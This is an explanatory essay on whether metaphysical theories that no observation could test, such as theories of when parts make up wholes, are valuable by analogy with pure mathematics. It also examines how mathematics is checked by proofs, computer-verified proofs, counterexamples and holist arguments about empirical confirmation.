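# Untestable Theories and the Comparison with Pure Mathematics

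## What does the comparison with mathematics claim?

Metaphysics is the part of philosophy that asks what exists and what things such as causes, parts, time and possibility are. Many of its theories have no consequences that anyone could check by observation, and critics since the eighteenth century have concluded that studying them is wasted effort. A common reply is that pure mathematics has no such consequences either, yet almost nobody thinks it is worthless. Sam Baron's *A Formal Apology for Metaphysics* (2018) develops this reply in detail. People who make the comparison draw different conclusions from it, some much bolder than others.

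### A question that no observation settles

When bricks in a garden are arranged as a wall, are there only the bricks, or is there also a wall that they make up? Philosophers use "the question of composition" for the general question of when several things make up a further thing.

One answer is "always". Any things make up a further thing, so the bricks make up a wall, and one of the bricks together with the Moon also makes up an object. Another answer is "never". On this view only the smallest things exist, whatever physics finds those to be, so strictly speaking there are no walls or bricks, only particles arranged like a wall. The remaining answer is "sometimes", and its defenders have to give a condition for when it happens. Baron quotes an example from the philosopher L. A. Paul that would mean the gardener exists but the wall does not: some things make up a further thing if and only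 if their activity constitutes a life.

Weighing the wall would not show who is right. The "always" theorist expects the scale to show the weight of the bricks, since the wall is not an extra load on top of them, and the "never" theorist expects the same reading from the particles alone. An X-ray or a chemical analysis would not help either, because all three theorists agree about which particles are where and what they are doing. They disagree only about whether those particles make up anything. Looking doesn't settle the question, because particles in a wall-like arrangement would reflect light just as a wall would.

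### What it takes to be untestable

An observational consequence of a theory is something we should observe if the theory is true, so looking for it could count for or against the theory. The philosopher of science Karl Popper liked to illustrate this with Einstein's theory of gravitation. The theory implies that the sun bends starlight, so stars close to the sun should look slightly shifted away from it. Astronomers can measure the shift by photographing those stars during an eclipse and again at night. Popper (1962) pointed out in *Science* that the eclipse expedition of 1919 put the theory at real risk, because the absence of the shift would have refuted it. None of the three answers about the wall is at risk of being refuted in this way.

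Some claims are untestable only at present, because we cannot yet carry out the test. In *Language, Truth and Logic*, written in the 1930s, the English philosopher A. J. Ayer gave the example of the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. No rocket could then take anyone there, but Ayer knew what he would have to see to settle the matter. (A Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959.) Other claims are untestable in principle. Ayer's example, picked at random, was the metaphysician F. H. Bradley's statement that the Absolute enters into evolution and progress but is itself incapable of them. Ayer could not conceive of any observation that would bear on it. The question about the wall also looks untestable in principle, since a better microscope would not help.

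The phrase "in principle" is ambiguous, however. Ayer used it to mark the limits of what we can conceive of observing. James Ladyman and Don Ross, philosophers of science who led the recent attack on metaphysics, use it differently. In a passage that Baron quotes, they call something beyond our capacity to investigate when, according to science, information about it could never reach us or our instruments. A region whose light can never arrive here would be beyond investigation in their sense, though we can easily imagine what we would see if we were there. Composition seems untestable in principle in both senses.

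Another difficulty is that hardly any theory has observational consequences by itself. Mike McLeod and Josh Parsons illustrate this with the old wave theory of light, on which light is a wave in an all-pervading medium called the ether. In the 1880s Michelson and Morley tried to measure the Earth's speed relative to the ether, and they found none wherever they tried. Most physicists kept the wave theory for another twenty years or so, supposing that motion through the ether distorted the apparatus by just enough to hide the effect. The wave theory combined with this supposition fits the result, so McLeod and Parsons conclude in *Maclaurin and Dyke on Analytic Metaphysics* that the wave theory alone never implied a different result. Requiring a theory to have observational consequences on its own would therefore rule out respectable physics along with metaphysics.

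The obvious repair, letting a theory be combined with auxiliary hypotheses, makes every theory pass. Isaiah Berlin noticed in 1938 that any theory can be paired with a hypothesis of the form "if this theory is true, we will observe such-and-such". For example, the "never" answer combined with "if nothing ever makes up anything, this kettle will boil at noon" implies that the kettle will boil at noon, which we can observe. McLeod and Parsons add that requiring a proper hypothesis instead of a bare if-then sentence doesn't help, since one could always postulate an all-knowing being who answers questions about composition out loud.

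A natural response is to allow only helpers that we have some independent reason to believe, which rules out the one about the kettle. This preserves the idea of a test, but it makes testability depend on what we know about the world, and that changes. McLeod and Parsons ask who in 1897 would have guessed that physics could supply evidence against an objective division between past, present and future, as relativity theory later did. So we may have to revise a judgment that a theory is untestable in principle. For composition, nobody has yet found a believable helper that would separate the three answers.

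### Axioms, theorems and walls

Pure mathematics is mathematics that people pursue without an application in view. Its practitioners start from axioms, which are statements they take as starting points, and derive theorems from them. Here is a very small example. Suppose a relation, written ≤, obeys three axioms:

1. Everything bears the relation to itself: x ≤ x.
2. If x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z.
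3. If x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x and y are the same thing.

x is *strictly below* y when x ≤ y and x and y are different things. Three things cannot form a loop in which x is strictly below y, y is strictly below z, and z is strictly below x. If they did, axiom 2 would give x ≤ z. Since z ≤ x as well, x and z would be the same thing by axiom 3, which is impossible if z is strictly below x.

It is hard to see what observation could count against this theorem. In rock, paper, scissors, the relation "loses to" runs in a loop, but we conclude that "loses to" does not obey the axioms, not that the theorem is false. This is the usual explanation of why pure mathematics has no observational consequences, though some philosophers reject it.

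The symbol ≤ could stand for "is no greater than" among numbers or for "is part of", and the three axioms are the usual starting point for formal theories of parts and wholes. So a metaphysician who studies parts can prove theorems just as a mathematician can. But the axioms do not answer the question about the wall. They hold both in an imaginary world that contains only two particles and in one that also contains a third thing which the particles make up. To get the "always" or the "never" answer, one has to add it as a further axiom, and a mathematician is free to study the results of adding either.

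### Why critics of metaphysics spared mathematics

The comparison grew out of a long series of attacks on metaphysics by critics who wanted to spare mathematics. They gave different reasons for exempting it, and a defender of metaphysics has to ask whether any of those reasons also applies to metaphysics.

David Hume ended his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) with a test for books of theology or "school metaphysics". If a book contains neither reasoning about quantity or number nor reasoning from experience about matters of fact, he wrote, "Commit it then to the flames". Hume thought only experience can establish a matter of fact, because we can always conceive its opposite without contradiction. We can't rule out by pure reason that a falling pebble might put out the sun. Quantities and numbers allow long proofs because their parts are all alike, so the relations between them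 can become intricate. Outside mathematics, he thought, apparent proofs only unpack definitions. For example, if injustice means a violation of property, it follows at once that there can be no injustice where there is no property. He called every attempt to extend demonstration beyond quantity and number mere sophistry, so he would not have given the axioms for parts and wholes the same exemption as mathematics just because of their form.

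The logical positivists, a movement that formed around Moritz Schlick in Vienna in the 1920s, redrew the line in terms of meaning. Ayer, their best-known advocate in English, held that a sentence about the world is meaningful only if some possible experience bears on its truth. He exempted mathematics because he thought it was not about the world. Its propositions, he wrote, "simply record our determination to use symbols in a certain fashion", and experience cannot refute a decision about symbols. He classed metaphysical sentences as literally senseless because they are neither hypotheses about experience nor true by meaning alone. One of his examples resembles the question about the wall. Some philosophers hold that reality is one substance and others that it is many, and Ayer dismissed the dispute as fictitious because neither side can imagine an observation that would help settle it.

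This position failed, partly because of the helping hypotheses. Ayer had tried to define a factual sentence as one that, together with other premises, lets us deduce observations that those premises alone would not yield. Berlin aimed his trick at this definition. McLeod and Parsons report that Ayer accepted the objection and published a more complicated version, that critics showed this version to be trivial too, and that a series of patches and counterexamples followed. The American philosopher W. V. Quine separately criticized the exemption for mathematics by attacking the idea of truth by meaning.

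Popper instead wanted to know what separates Einstein's theory from astrology, or from the psychology of Alfred Adler, who once confidently explained the case of a child he had never seen, going only on Popper's description. Popper answered that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. He considered irrefutability a vice in a theory that claims to be scientific, but he denied that falsifiability measures a theory's worth or meaning. If a theory turns out to be metaphysical, he wrote, "it is not thereby found to be unimportant". He thought that nearly all scientific theories originate in myths, and cited the ancient Greek philosopher Parmenides, whose unchanging universe he saw as a forerunner of Einstein's. But he insisted that a metaphysical theory cannot claim empirical support.

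### The naturalist argument

Current critics have mostly dropped the charge of meaninglessness and now argue from naturalism, which in this debate is the view that science is our only source of knowledge of the actual world. Ladyman and Ross, in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), argue that only a metaphysics based on contemporary science can contribute to objective knowledge. They call their position a non-positivist version of verificationism. Melnyk (2011), in *Can Metaphysics Be Naturalized?*, explains the name by saying that they, like the positivists, want to identify questions we can safely ignore, but their reason for ignoring a question is that we cannot investigate it.

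Under their strict rule, the only reason to take a new metaphysical claim seriously is that it would help show how two or more scientific hypotheses, at least one of them from fundamental physics, explain more together than they do separately. *The Principle of Naturalistic Closure and Naughty Metaphysics* (2012), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, quotes the rule in full. Its author doubts that the rule excludes the right claims, and worries in the discussion below the post that it would also stop work on Gödel's solutions of Einstein's equations, in which a path through spacetime can loop back to its own past.

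James Maclaurin and Heather Dyke gave a second version of the attack in 2012. They object to any philosophical theory that makes a claim about what exists but has, in principle, no observable consequences. Their example is the question of whether a statue and the lump of clay it consists of are one thing or two. They argue that we deduce the same observations from either answer, whatever auxiliary hypotheses we add. They deny that such a theory belongs to the pursuit of knowledge about the objective world, because it "cannot be harnessed for practical effect", a phrase that Baron quotes.

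Baron puts the common core of these attacks roughly as follows:

1. Science is the only source of knowledge of the actual world.
2. Science produces this knowledge by gathering observations that confirm or disconfirm theories.
3. Many metaphysical theories, those about composition among them, have no observational consequences, even in principle.
4. So the study of these theories produces no knowledge of the actual world.
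5. The study of these theories is valuable only if it produces knowledge of the actual world.
6. So the study of these theories has no value.

One can resist this argument in several places. Melnyk, though sympathetic to the critics, doubts Ladyman and Ross's case for premise 1. They argue that scientific methods are the best refinements of the methods we use in everyday life, such as in police work or car repair. Melnyk agrees but points out that science may have left some useful everyday method unrefined. A metaphysician could also attack premise 3 by finding observations that bear on the disputed theories. Jonathan Schaffer has used quantum entanglement to support the thesis that the whole cosmos is more basic than its parts. Entangled particles have joint properties that do not follow from the properties and relations of each. Melnyk answers that entanglement favours the thesis only if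 one object can be more basic than another in Schaffer's sense, and that science gives no reason to believe this.

One can also accept the conclusion and reform the subject. Dyke and Maclaurin (2013) reply to McLeod and Parsons in this way in *What Shall We Do with Analytic Metaphysics?*. They want philosophers to treat some metaphysical questions as questions about our concepts. The dispute about the wall might then become a dispute about how we use, or ought to use, the word "thing".

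### Baron's reply

Baron grants premises 1 to 3 and attacks premise 5, the assumption that only knowledge of the actual world could make metaphysics valuable. He looks for a kind of value that the critics already recognise, because a defence such as "metaphysics is fun" would not persuade anyone who doubts that the subject should continue. He finds that value in pure mathematics. Maclaurin and Dyke write that they have "no concerns about ordinary mathematical problem-solving", and Ladyman and Ross say that mathematics and science have "undoubtedly borne fruits of great value".

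Baron argues that naturalists ought to value pure mathematics even though it has no observational consequences. If they still condemn metaphysics, they must name something that makes mathematics valuable and that metaphysics lacks. He considers four candidates: knowledge may be good in itself, proof may make mathematical knowledge unusually secure, mathematical results may illuminate one another, and pure mathematics often finds uses in science. He argues that each of these gives metaphysics whatever value it gives mathematics. He concludes that naturalists must either accept that metaphysics has value or deny that pure mathematics does.

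All this assumes that metaphysics produces knowledge of something. Baron thinks it produces at least knowledge of models, which are abstract structures that represent how causation or composition might work. Someone who has worked through the "always" answer knows what it would be like for any things at all to make up a further thing, and nothing we know about the world rules that out. Baron is willing to suppose, for the sake of argument, that metaphysicians never discover which model is correct.

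He denies that metaphysics is just like mathematics and concedes that it is arguably less valuable. He believes it is valuable enough to justify its share of scarce money and talent, but leaves the defence of that belief to another paper. The argument also applies only to critics who value pure mathematics, since someone who thought pure mathematics worthless could accept every step and still dismiss metaphysics.

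### Three claims

It helps to separate three things that a person might want the comparison to establish.

The modest claim is that being untestable in principle does not by itself make a theory worthless. One good example is enough to establish this, without assuming anything about metaphysics. Pure mathematics is such an example if it has no observational consequences, even in principle, and if its value does not depend on hidden ones. If the success of physics tests mathematics along with everything else, as Quine thought, the example would be in doubt and defenders of the claim would need another.

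Baron defends the stronger parity claim, that the reasons for valuing pure mathematics are also reasons for valuing philosophy that is untestable in principle. Both subjects' lack of tests does not establish this, because they may differ in the features that make up for it. Defending the parity claim requires identifying what makes pure mathematics valuable and showing that theories of composition have the same features to a degree that matters. Melnyk considered the comparison some years before Baron's paper and rejected it. He observed that mathematicians agree almost unanimously on a vast and growing body of results while metaphysicians go on disagreeing, which suggests that metaphysicians have no reliable method for finding out what is true. More recently, Arroyo and Arenhart (2026) argued in *Why metaphysics is not like mathematics* that the two subjects differ in the grounds and the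 domain of their application to science, and that arguments for the value of metaphysics to science often presuppose that value.

The coherence claim is about belief, whereas the parity claim is about worth. According to the coherence claim, we may judge a philosophical theory that is untestable in principle by its internal coherence, as we judge mathematics. A theory is coherent in this sense if no contradiction can be derived from it and its parts support one another. For the claim to succeed, mathematicians must in fact be content with coherence, and coherence must be able to settle philosophical questions. The wall example shows why the second condition is hard to meet. As far as anyone can tell, the "always" and "never" answers are both consistent, but they contradict each other about the same bricks. A mathematician who meets two consistent but conflicting sets of axioms can study both,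 and many would say that each is true of its own structures, a view called pluralism. A metaphysician could say something similar about composition, but would then no longer be asking whether there is a wall in the garden. For coherence to settle that question, the parts of one theory would have to support one another better than the parts of the other, and this would have to be a sign that the theory is true. Baron's reply does not depend on any of this, since it could succeed even if nobody ever had a reason to believe in the wall.

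## Is pure mathematics really untestable?

The comparison rests on the premise that pure mathematics has no observational consequences. Mathematicians still have very effective ways of checking claims without observation. They look for mistakes, and a single number has sometimes refuted a conjecture that people had believed for decades. A metaphysician whose theory is untestable in principle may lack these checks too. Some philosophers reject the premise because, like W. V. Quine, they think observation tests mathematics indirectly whenever it tests a science that uses mathematics.

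### Checking a proof

Take the proof that three things cannot form a loop in which each is strictly below the next. Suppose that there is such a loop. Line by line, the proof then goes:

1. x ≤ y, because x is strictly below y.
2. y ≤ z, because y is strictly below z.
3. z ≤ x, and z and x are different things, because z is strictly below x.
4. x ≤ z, from lines 1 and 2 by axiom 2.
5. x and z are the same thing, from lines 3 and 4 by axiom 3.

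Line 5 contradicts line 3, so there is no such loop. To check line 4, a reader compares lines 1 and 2 with the pattern in axiom 2, which allows a step from x ≤ y and y ≤ z to x ≤ z. She doesn't need to know what ≤ stands for or judge whether the theorem is plausible. If line 2 were z ≤ y instead, the pattern would not match, and the author would have to agree with her that the proof goes wrong at line 4.

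A formal proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. Mathematicians write published proofs much more loosely, largely in ordinary language, and leave out steps they expect their colleagues to fill in. Clarke-Doane (2022), in *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy*, points out that formal proofs of mainstream theorems are usually too long for a human being to take in, and asks how the informal arguments that convince experts can be reliable evidence that a formal proof exists. Referees sometimes miss gaps, and a flawed proof can stay in the literature for years.

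Computers have narrowed this gap. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the user writes a proof in a strict language, and the program checks whether each step follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results. People still have to check that the theorem in the file is the one they meant to prove, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. In 2026 AI systems began to write such proofs for very hard theorems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a complete proof that its model Claude produced in about eleven days, using only Lean's three standard axioms. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. His proof has roughly 17 million lines of code, and the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib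 Initiative endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

A month earlier, the company Axiom Math had announced a machine-checked version of another huge proof, the classification of finite simple groups, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The classification lists the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. The human proof is 15,000 pages long, which Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* called unprecedented in the history of mathematics. The formalisation exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

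The checking program can have faults of its own. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that made Lean accept a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Our confidence in a machine-checked proof therefore depends partly on ordinary evidence about whether the software works, although what follows from the axioms does not depend on that evidence.

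### Refuting a conjecture

A single exception refutes a claim about all numbers. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, starting with 41, 43 and 47. At n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41, so the claim that it always gives a prime is false.

In 1919 the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya made a conjecture that was disproved only much later. It sorts the whole numbers into two groups, according to whether they have an odd or even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 10 = 2 × 5 has two and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. The number 1 has none, which counts as even. Up to 10 the groups are the same size, but up to 12 the odd group has seven numbers (2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 11 and 12) and the even group has five (1, 4, 6, 9 and 10). Pólya conjectured that from 2 onwards the even group never takes the lead. He had checked the numbers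 up to 100 and then up to 1,500, and the pattern held throughout. Baker (2024), in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*, takes these cases to have been Pólya's only grounds for believing the conjecture.

In 1958 the British mathematician C. B. Haselgrove proved the conjecture false without finding a counterexample. The odd group's lead rises and falls in a way that depends on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Haselgrove used computer-calculated zeros to show that the swings must somewhere be large enough to put the even group ahead, perhaps near 10^361. R. S. Lehman found a far smaller counterexample in 1960, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the smallest is 906,150,257. Up to that number, the even group has 453,075,129 members and the odd group has 453,075,128. Pólya had checked fewer than one in 600,000 of the cases before the first failure.

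If Pólya's conjecture were true, the Riemann hypothesis would follow. The conjecture's refutation ruled out that way of proving the hypothesis but was no evidence against it, and Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in another way.

Tanaka used a computer to sort the nine hundred million numbers, and somebody had to look at the output. So it may seem that Pólya's conjecture had an observational consequence after all, namely that a properly working machine with a correct program will never show the even group in the lead. This prediction relies on the helping hypothesis that our machines work, which we have independent reasons to believe, unlike the one about the kettle.

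This is a fair point, so the premise needs careful wording. Observing the computer's output tells us the result of a calculation that someone with enough time and paper could do herself. A loose wire might have changed the output, but the conjecture would still have been false. By contrast, the displaced star positions that astronomers photographed in 1919 were themselves what Einstein's theory was about. Defenders of the comparison need it to be true that pure mathematics implies nothing about how the physical world happens to be, and a computer search doesn't threaten that. But the search does reveal a difference between mathematics and metaphysics, because no believable hypothesis connects any printout with whether the bricks make up a wall.

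### Do many confirmed cases count?

Alan Baker has argued both for and against the view that Pólya was entitled to some confidence after 1,500 cases. In 2007 he held that checking cases gives no support to a claim about all numbers. There are infinitely many numbers, so every sample is a vanishing fraction of them. Numbers also differ in ways that depend on their size, a point Baker took from Gottlob Frege. Every number between 200 and 300 has at most eight prime factors, for example, while 10^10 has twenty. Finally, we can check only numbers small enough to write down in ordinary notation, which Baker called "minute". He conceded that none of these features alone rules out generalising, since biologists also generalise about varied and open-ended populations. Together, though, they mean that every sample consists of small numbers, when we already know that size makes a difference.

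Baker had one possible example of a claim that holds for all the minute numbers and fails later. Mathematicians have a standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number. It is too high in every case anyone has computed, but they have known since 1914 that it is sometimes too low. In 2007 Baker could say that, if the Riemann hypothesis was false, the first failure might lie beyond the minute numbers. But Saouter and Demichel proved in 2010, without assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that the estimate first fails at or before a number a little over 10^316, which is easy to write down.

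In his 2024 paper, Baker still holds that our samples are biased but denies that this makes them useless. Suppose we test a conjecture about the limits of human strength on a thousand professional athletes. The sample is biased towards the people most likely to break the limit, so if none of them does, the conjecture gains more support than it would from a thousand people picked at random. Baker thinks that the numbers up to 1,000 are like the athletes. They contain a great variety of squares, primes and other notable kinds of number, whereas beyond 500² one can find a thousand consecutive numbers without a square. They also contain most of the extreme cases, where general claims tend to break down. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and it has to specify "greater than 2" because the smallest even number is an exception.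 Baker reasons that if some property of a large number makes it a counterexample, some number below 1,000 probably has that property too.

This argument is more convincing for claims about individual numbers than for Pólya's. His conjecture fails at 906,150,257 because of a running total over all the numbers up to that point, and variety among the first thousand numbers does little to reveal a slow swing in such a total. Baker could reply that he claims only some support for such conjectures, and that evidence can support a claim that turns out to be false. He also keeps deductive proof as the gold standard. By the time he wrote, computers had confirmed Goldbach's conjecture up to about 4 × 10^18, and mathematicians still did not count it as a theorem.

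### Falsifiers without observation

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who worked alongside Popper at the London School of Economics, thought that mathematics was closer to science than this contrast between proof and evidence suggests. For Popper, a potential falsifier of a theory is a statement reporting a possible observation that would contradict it. In his 1976 essay *A Renaissance of Empiricism in the Recent Philosophy of Mathematics?*, Lakatos described two kinds of potential falsifier for a formal mathematical theory. One is a contradiction derived from the axioms. The other, which he called heuristic, is a theorem that mathematicians already accept informally and that the formal theory contradicts. Suppose that a new set of axioms for arithmetic implied that some number can be broken down into primes in two different ways. Mathematicians would conclude that the axioms were wrong, because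 they knew this was impossible long before formal theories existed.

A theorem can count against the axioms it follows from, just as a failed prediction counts against a law of physics. Lakatos called theories that work this way quasi-empirical. They are only "quasi" empirical because the test doesn't involve observation.

A counterexample also leaves people some freedom about what to give up. Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* follows the history of Euler's formula, corners − edges + faces = 2, for solids with flat faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One can take this as a refutation or say that the hollow cube isn't the kind of solid the formula was meant for. Either way the arithmetic is beyond dispute, and anyone who keeps the formula has to state which solids it covers.

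In principle, metaphysical theories have potential falsifiers of both kinds. A contradiction would refute any of the answers about composition. The judgement that there is a wall in the garden looks like a heuristic falsifier of the "never" answer, but defenders of that answer explain the judgement away. Few mathematicians would accept someone treating unique prime factorisation that way. The question of how much weight to give such judgements also arises for mathematical axioms.

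### Does science test mathematics?

So far the checks have all come from inside mathematics. Quine thought mathematics is also checked from outside, because it shares in the successes and failures of science.

Quine's starting point is evidential holism. Its uncontroversial part is that a hypothesis seldom implies anything observable on its own, as the ether experiments illustrated. Morrison's *Evidential Holism* notes that even Elliott Sober, one of Quine's sharpest critics on mathematics, calls this an "unexceptional observation". Philosophers have drawn much more controversial conclusions from versions of holism, such as that all knowledge is empirical.

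Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path they had calculated. Their calculation used Newton's laws, a list of known planets and mathematics, and the discrepancy showed only that at least one of these was wrong. They added a planet to the list and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, some of them looked for another unknown planet, this time inside Mercury's orbit. There is none, and Einstein solved the problem by replacing Newton's law of gravitation. Nobody blamed the calculus in either case, though Quine thought that in principle they could have. We spare mathematics because so much else depends on it that changing it would disrupt more than adding a planet. Quine wrote in 1951 that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science", though he later found that wording needlessly strong.

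Quine and Hilary Putnam used this picture to argue that mathematical objects exist. Weir (2023), in *Putnam, Gödel and Mathematical Realism Revisited*, describes the argument as a move from the indispensability of mathematics, by way of holism about confirmation, to abstract objects alongside physical ones. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. When observations confirm a scientific theory, they confirm everything that the theory needs in order to yield its predictions.
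2. Our best scientific theories need mathematics.
3. So the observations that confirm these theories also confirm the mathematics in them.
4. So we have the same kind of reason to believe in numbers as in electrons.

Einstein's prediction for the eclipse illustrates premise 2. His theory implies that light grazing the sun bends by 1.75 seconds of arc, about a thousandth of the moon's apparent width. Physicists get this figure by solving equations for a curved four-dimensional spacetime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics* remarks that it is hard to imagine how anyone could even state general relativity without a lot of mathematics. According to Quine, if the 1919 photographs confirmed the theory, they also confirmed this mathematics.

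The argument covers only mathematics that science uses, which leaves out much of what pure mathematicians do. Mark Colyvan tries to extend it to mathematics that science uses indirectly. In a passage that Baron quotes, Colyvan says that if set theory with its infinite sets is indispensable for analysis (the theory behind calculus), and analysis is indispensable for physics, then set theory is indispensable for physics. If that works, a great deal of pure mathematics is testable, and Baron can't use it as his example of something untestable.

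#### Field's reply

Hartry Field thought the indispensability argument was the only serious argument for the truth of mathematics, and he tried to defeat it in *Science Without Numbers* (1980). His main idea is that good mathematics is conservative. A mathematical theory M is conservative if, for any set N of claims that are only about physical things, every conclusion about physical things that follows from N and M together already follows from N alone.

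In one of his examples, there are exactly 21 aardvarks, each has exactly three bugs on it, and each bug is on exactly one aardvark, so there are exactly 63 bugs. Most people get there by multiplying 21 by 3. But one can also derive the conclusion by logic alone, by saying that there is an aardvark, and another one different from it, and so on, and then doing the same for the bugs. Multiplying saves a lot of work but leads to no new conclusions about bugs. By contrast, a theory that implied that there are at least a million physical objects would not be conservative, even if it were free of contradictions.

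If mathematics is conservative, any prediction made with its help already follows from the physical assumptions alone. A false prediction therefore shows that at least one of those assumptions is false, and a true prediction is no evidence for the mathematics. To apply this argument in practice, one has to be able to state the physical assumptions without numbers. Field did this for Newton's theory of gravitation by replacing numerical distances with relations among points of space and time, such as one point lying between two others, or two points being as far apart as another two. Whether anyone can do the same for all of modern physics is disputed. David Malament argued early on that it would be especially hard for quantum mechanics.

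#### Sober's objection

Elliott Sober's 1993 objection, which doesn't require rewriting physics, rests on his view that evidence works by comparison. An observation O favours hypothesis H₁ over hypothesis H₂ when O is more probable if H₁ is true than if H₂ is true, that is, when P(O | H₁) > P(O | H₂).

The eclipse is a good case to try this on. If light is a stream of particles that obey Newton's law, it should bend by about 0.87 seconds of arc, half of Einstein's figure. If, to make up some numbers, the photographs had a probability of 0.2 if Einstein was right and 0.02 if Newton was, they would favour Einstein over Newton by ten to one. Both calculations use the calculus, so the comparison gives it no support. The photographs could favour the calculus only over a rival that gave them a lower probability. General relativity without the calculus gives no figure for the bending, so there is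 nothing to compare.

Sober also noticed that failed predictions are never counted against mathematics. If the success of Einstein's theory supported the mathematics it used, then the failure to find a planet inside Mercury's orbit should have counted against the mathematics used to predict it. Holists answer that scientists prefer the revision that least disrupts their other beliefs. That explains why mathematics survives, but it would also survive if observations had no bearing on it. Geometry is the closest thing to a counterexample. After Einstein, physicists gave up Euclid's geometry as a description of space near the sun. But mathematicians kept all of Euclid's theorems, saying that they hold of flat spaces and that the space around the sun isn't flat.

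A holist can object that Sober sets the standard too high. Newton's and Einstein's calculations both assume that the sun has mass, so the photographs don't favour that assumption either, although it is obviously empirical. Sober has a good answer. We know what we would see if the sun had no mass (the planets would not orbit it, for example), so other observations test the assumption against a rival. It is much harder to say what we should expect to see if the calculus were false.

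Clarke-Doane sides with neither Quine nor Field. He argues that mathematical facts are not, in general, accessible to observation, and that we cannot do without them. After this dispute, the premise that pure mathematics is untestable in principle remains fairly plausible, though someone who fully accepts Quine's holism has no reason to grant it.

### Metaphysics inside scientific theories

Some defenders of metaphysics might hope that Quine is right, since scientific theories also contain ideas that came from metaphysics. Baron's favourite example is the extended mind thesis, the thesis that a phone someone relies on as a memory can literally be part of her mind. He holds that it has no observational consequences, yet researchers have used it to explain how people learn languages and how groups think. One objection is that if those explanations are any good, they have observational consequences,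 and then surely the thesis does too.

Baron answers by pointing to mathematics again. The mathematical core of a physical theory has no observational consequences on its own, but the whole theory does, and it may have them because of the mathematics. He thinks the same is true of a metaphysical core. The answer is reasonable, but it is awkward to combine with holism. If observations confirm everything a successful theory needs, they also confirm the metaphysics it needs. Metaphysics would then be respectable because it is tested, and its defenders would not need to compare it with untested mathematics.

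The comparison depends on what a scientific theory needs. Baron himself says that it is hard to find an empirical difference between a world where the phone is part of its owner's mind and a world where she uses it in just the same way but it isn't. A psychologist could therefore drop the extended mind thesis, keep the claim about how people use their phones, and make the same predictions. In Sober's terms, the observations are equally probable whether or not the thesis is true. Baron maintains that the thesis has become indispensable for explaining such things as group cognition, but the pattern of use seems to explain them. Removing the extended mind from psychology is much easier than removing calculus from general relativity. Theories of composition are easier still to remove, because an engineer can add any of the three answers to her calculation of the load on a wall without changing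 the result.

Nina Emery (2023) defends a connection between science and metaphysics based on method. She argues that people who take science as their guide should have the same attitude to theories in both fields. If they think the best scientific theories are probably close to the truth, they should think the same of the best metaphysical theories, and if they regard scientific theories merely as useful tools, they should regard metaphysical theories that way too. Arroyo and Morganti (2025), in *Naturalistic Metaphysics and the Parity Thesis*, call this the parity thesis. Baron defends a different parity claim, about what makes the two subjects valuable rather than what to believe.

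Emery begins with a claim most naturalists accept, that metaphysics should not contradict our best science. She argues that we should accept it because science has the best methods for finding out what the world is like, and that metaphysicians should therefore use those methods too. These methods include both fitting the data and weighing features such as simplicity and explanatory power. Two fields with the same methods and subject matter have the same goals, and fields with the same goals deserve the same attitude.

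Arroyo and Morganti grant all of this except the last step. Scientists work with a shared picture of the world and still have far more confidence in electrons than in gravitons, which are so far hypothetical. Like many philosophers since Thomas Kuhn, Arroyo and Morganti do not regard simplicity or elegance as signs of truth. The best philosophical arguments that a scientific theory is true rest instead on successful predictions of new phenomena, our ability to manipulate the things the theory describes, and agreement between independent lines of evidence. Typical metaphysical theories have none of these. The extraordinary success of quantum mechanics, for example, leaves open whether quantum particles are individual objects, each with its own identity. Someone who believes quantum mechanics can accept either answer or neither. Arroyo and Morganti do agree with Emery that a naturalist who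 doubts scientific theories should not put more trust in metaphysical ones.

Arroyo and Morganti do not conclude that metaphysicians should give up. They think a metaphysical hypothesis can help us understand something better even if we don't believe it, much as some philosophers recommend using scientific theories without believing them. But in defending the value of metaphysics this way, they concede that the success of science doesn't show which metaphysical theory is true. Their reply also counts against holists who would give everything people attach to quantum mechanics equal credit for its success. If Arroyo and Morganti are right, only the parts that contributed to the predictions earn credit.

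### Who decides that a claim is established?

Even if observation helps neither metaphysics nor pure mathematics much, the two may differ in their other checks. Metaphysicians can prove theorems. Baron lists axiom systems for parts and wholes, for time, and for grounding, the relation that holds when one fact obtains in virtue of another. He thinks one could formalise pretty much any metaphysical theory, and Lean could check the proofs. The axiom that any things make up a further thing implies that one of the bricks and the Moon make up an object. A defender of the "never" answer accepts the implication but rejects the axiom. Baron suspects that metaphysicians seldom bother with formal proofs because they care more about what is really the case.

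Baron concludes that mathematical knowledge is no more secure than metaphysical knowledge, because mathematicians also disagree about axioms, and even about which logic is correct. Such disputes exist, and some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms. But these disputes rarely prevent mathematicians from agreeing on whether someone has proved a theorem from given axioms. A mathematician who rejects a principle used in a proof can still check the proof and say exactly which principle she objects to.

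People have drawn the same contrast in ethics. Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, quotes James Rachels, who asked how we know moral facts and observed that mathematics has proofs, but that such familiar methods do not give us access to moral facts.

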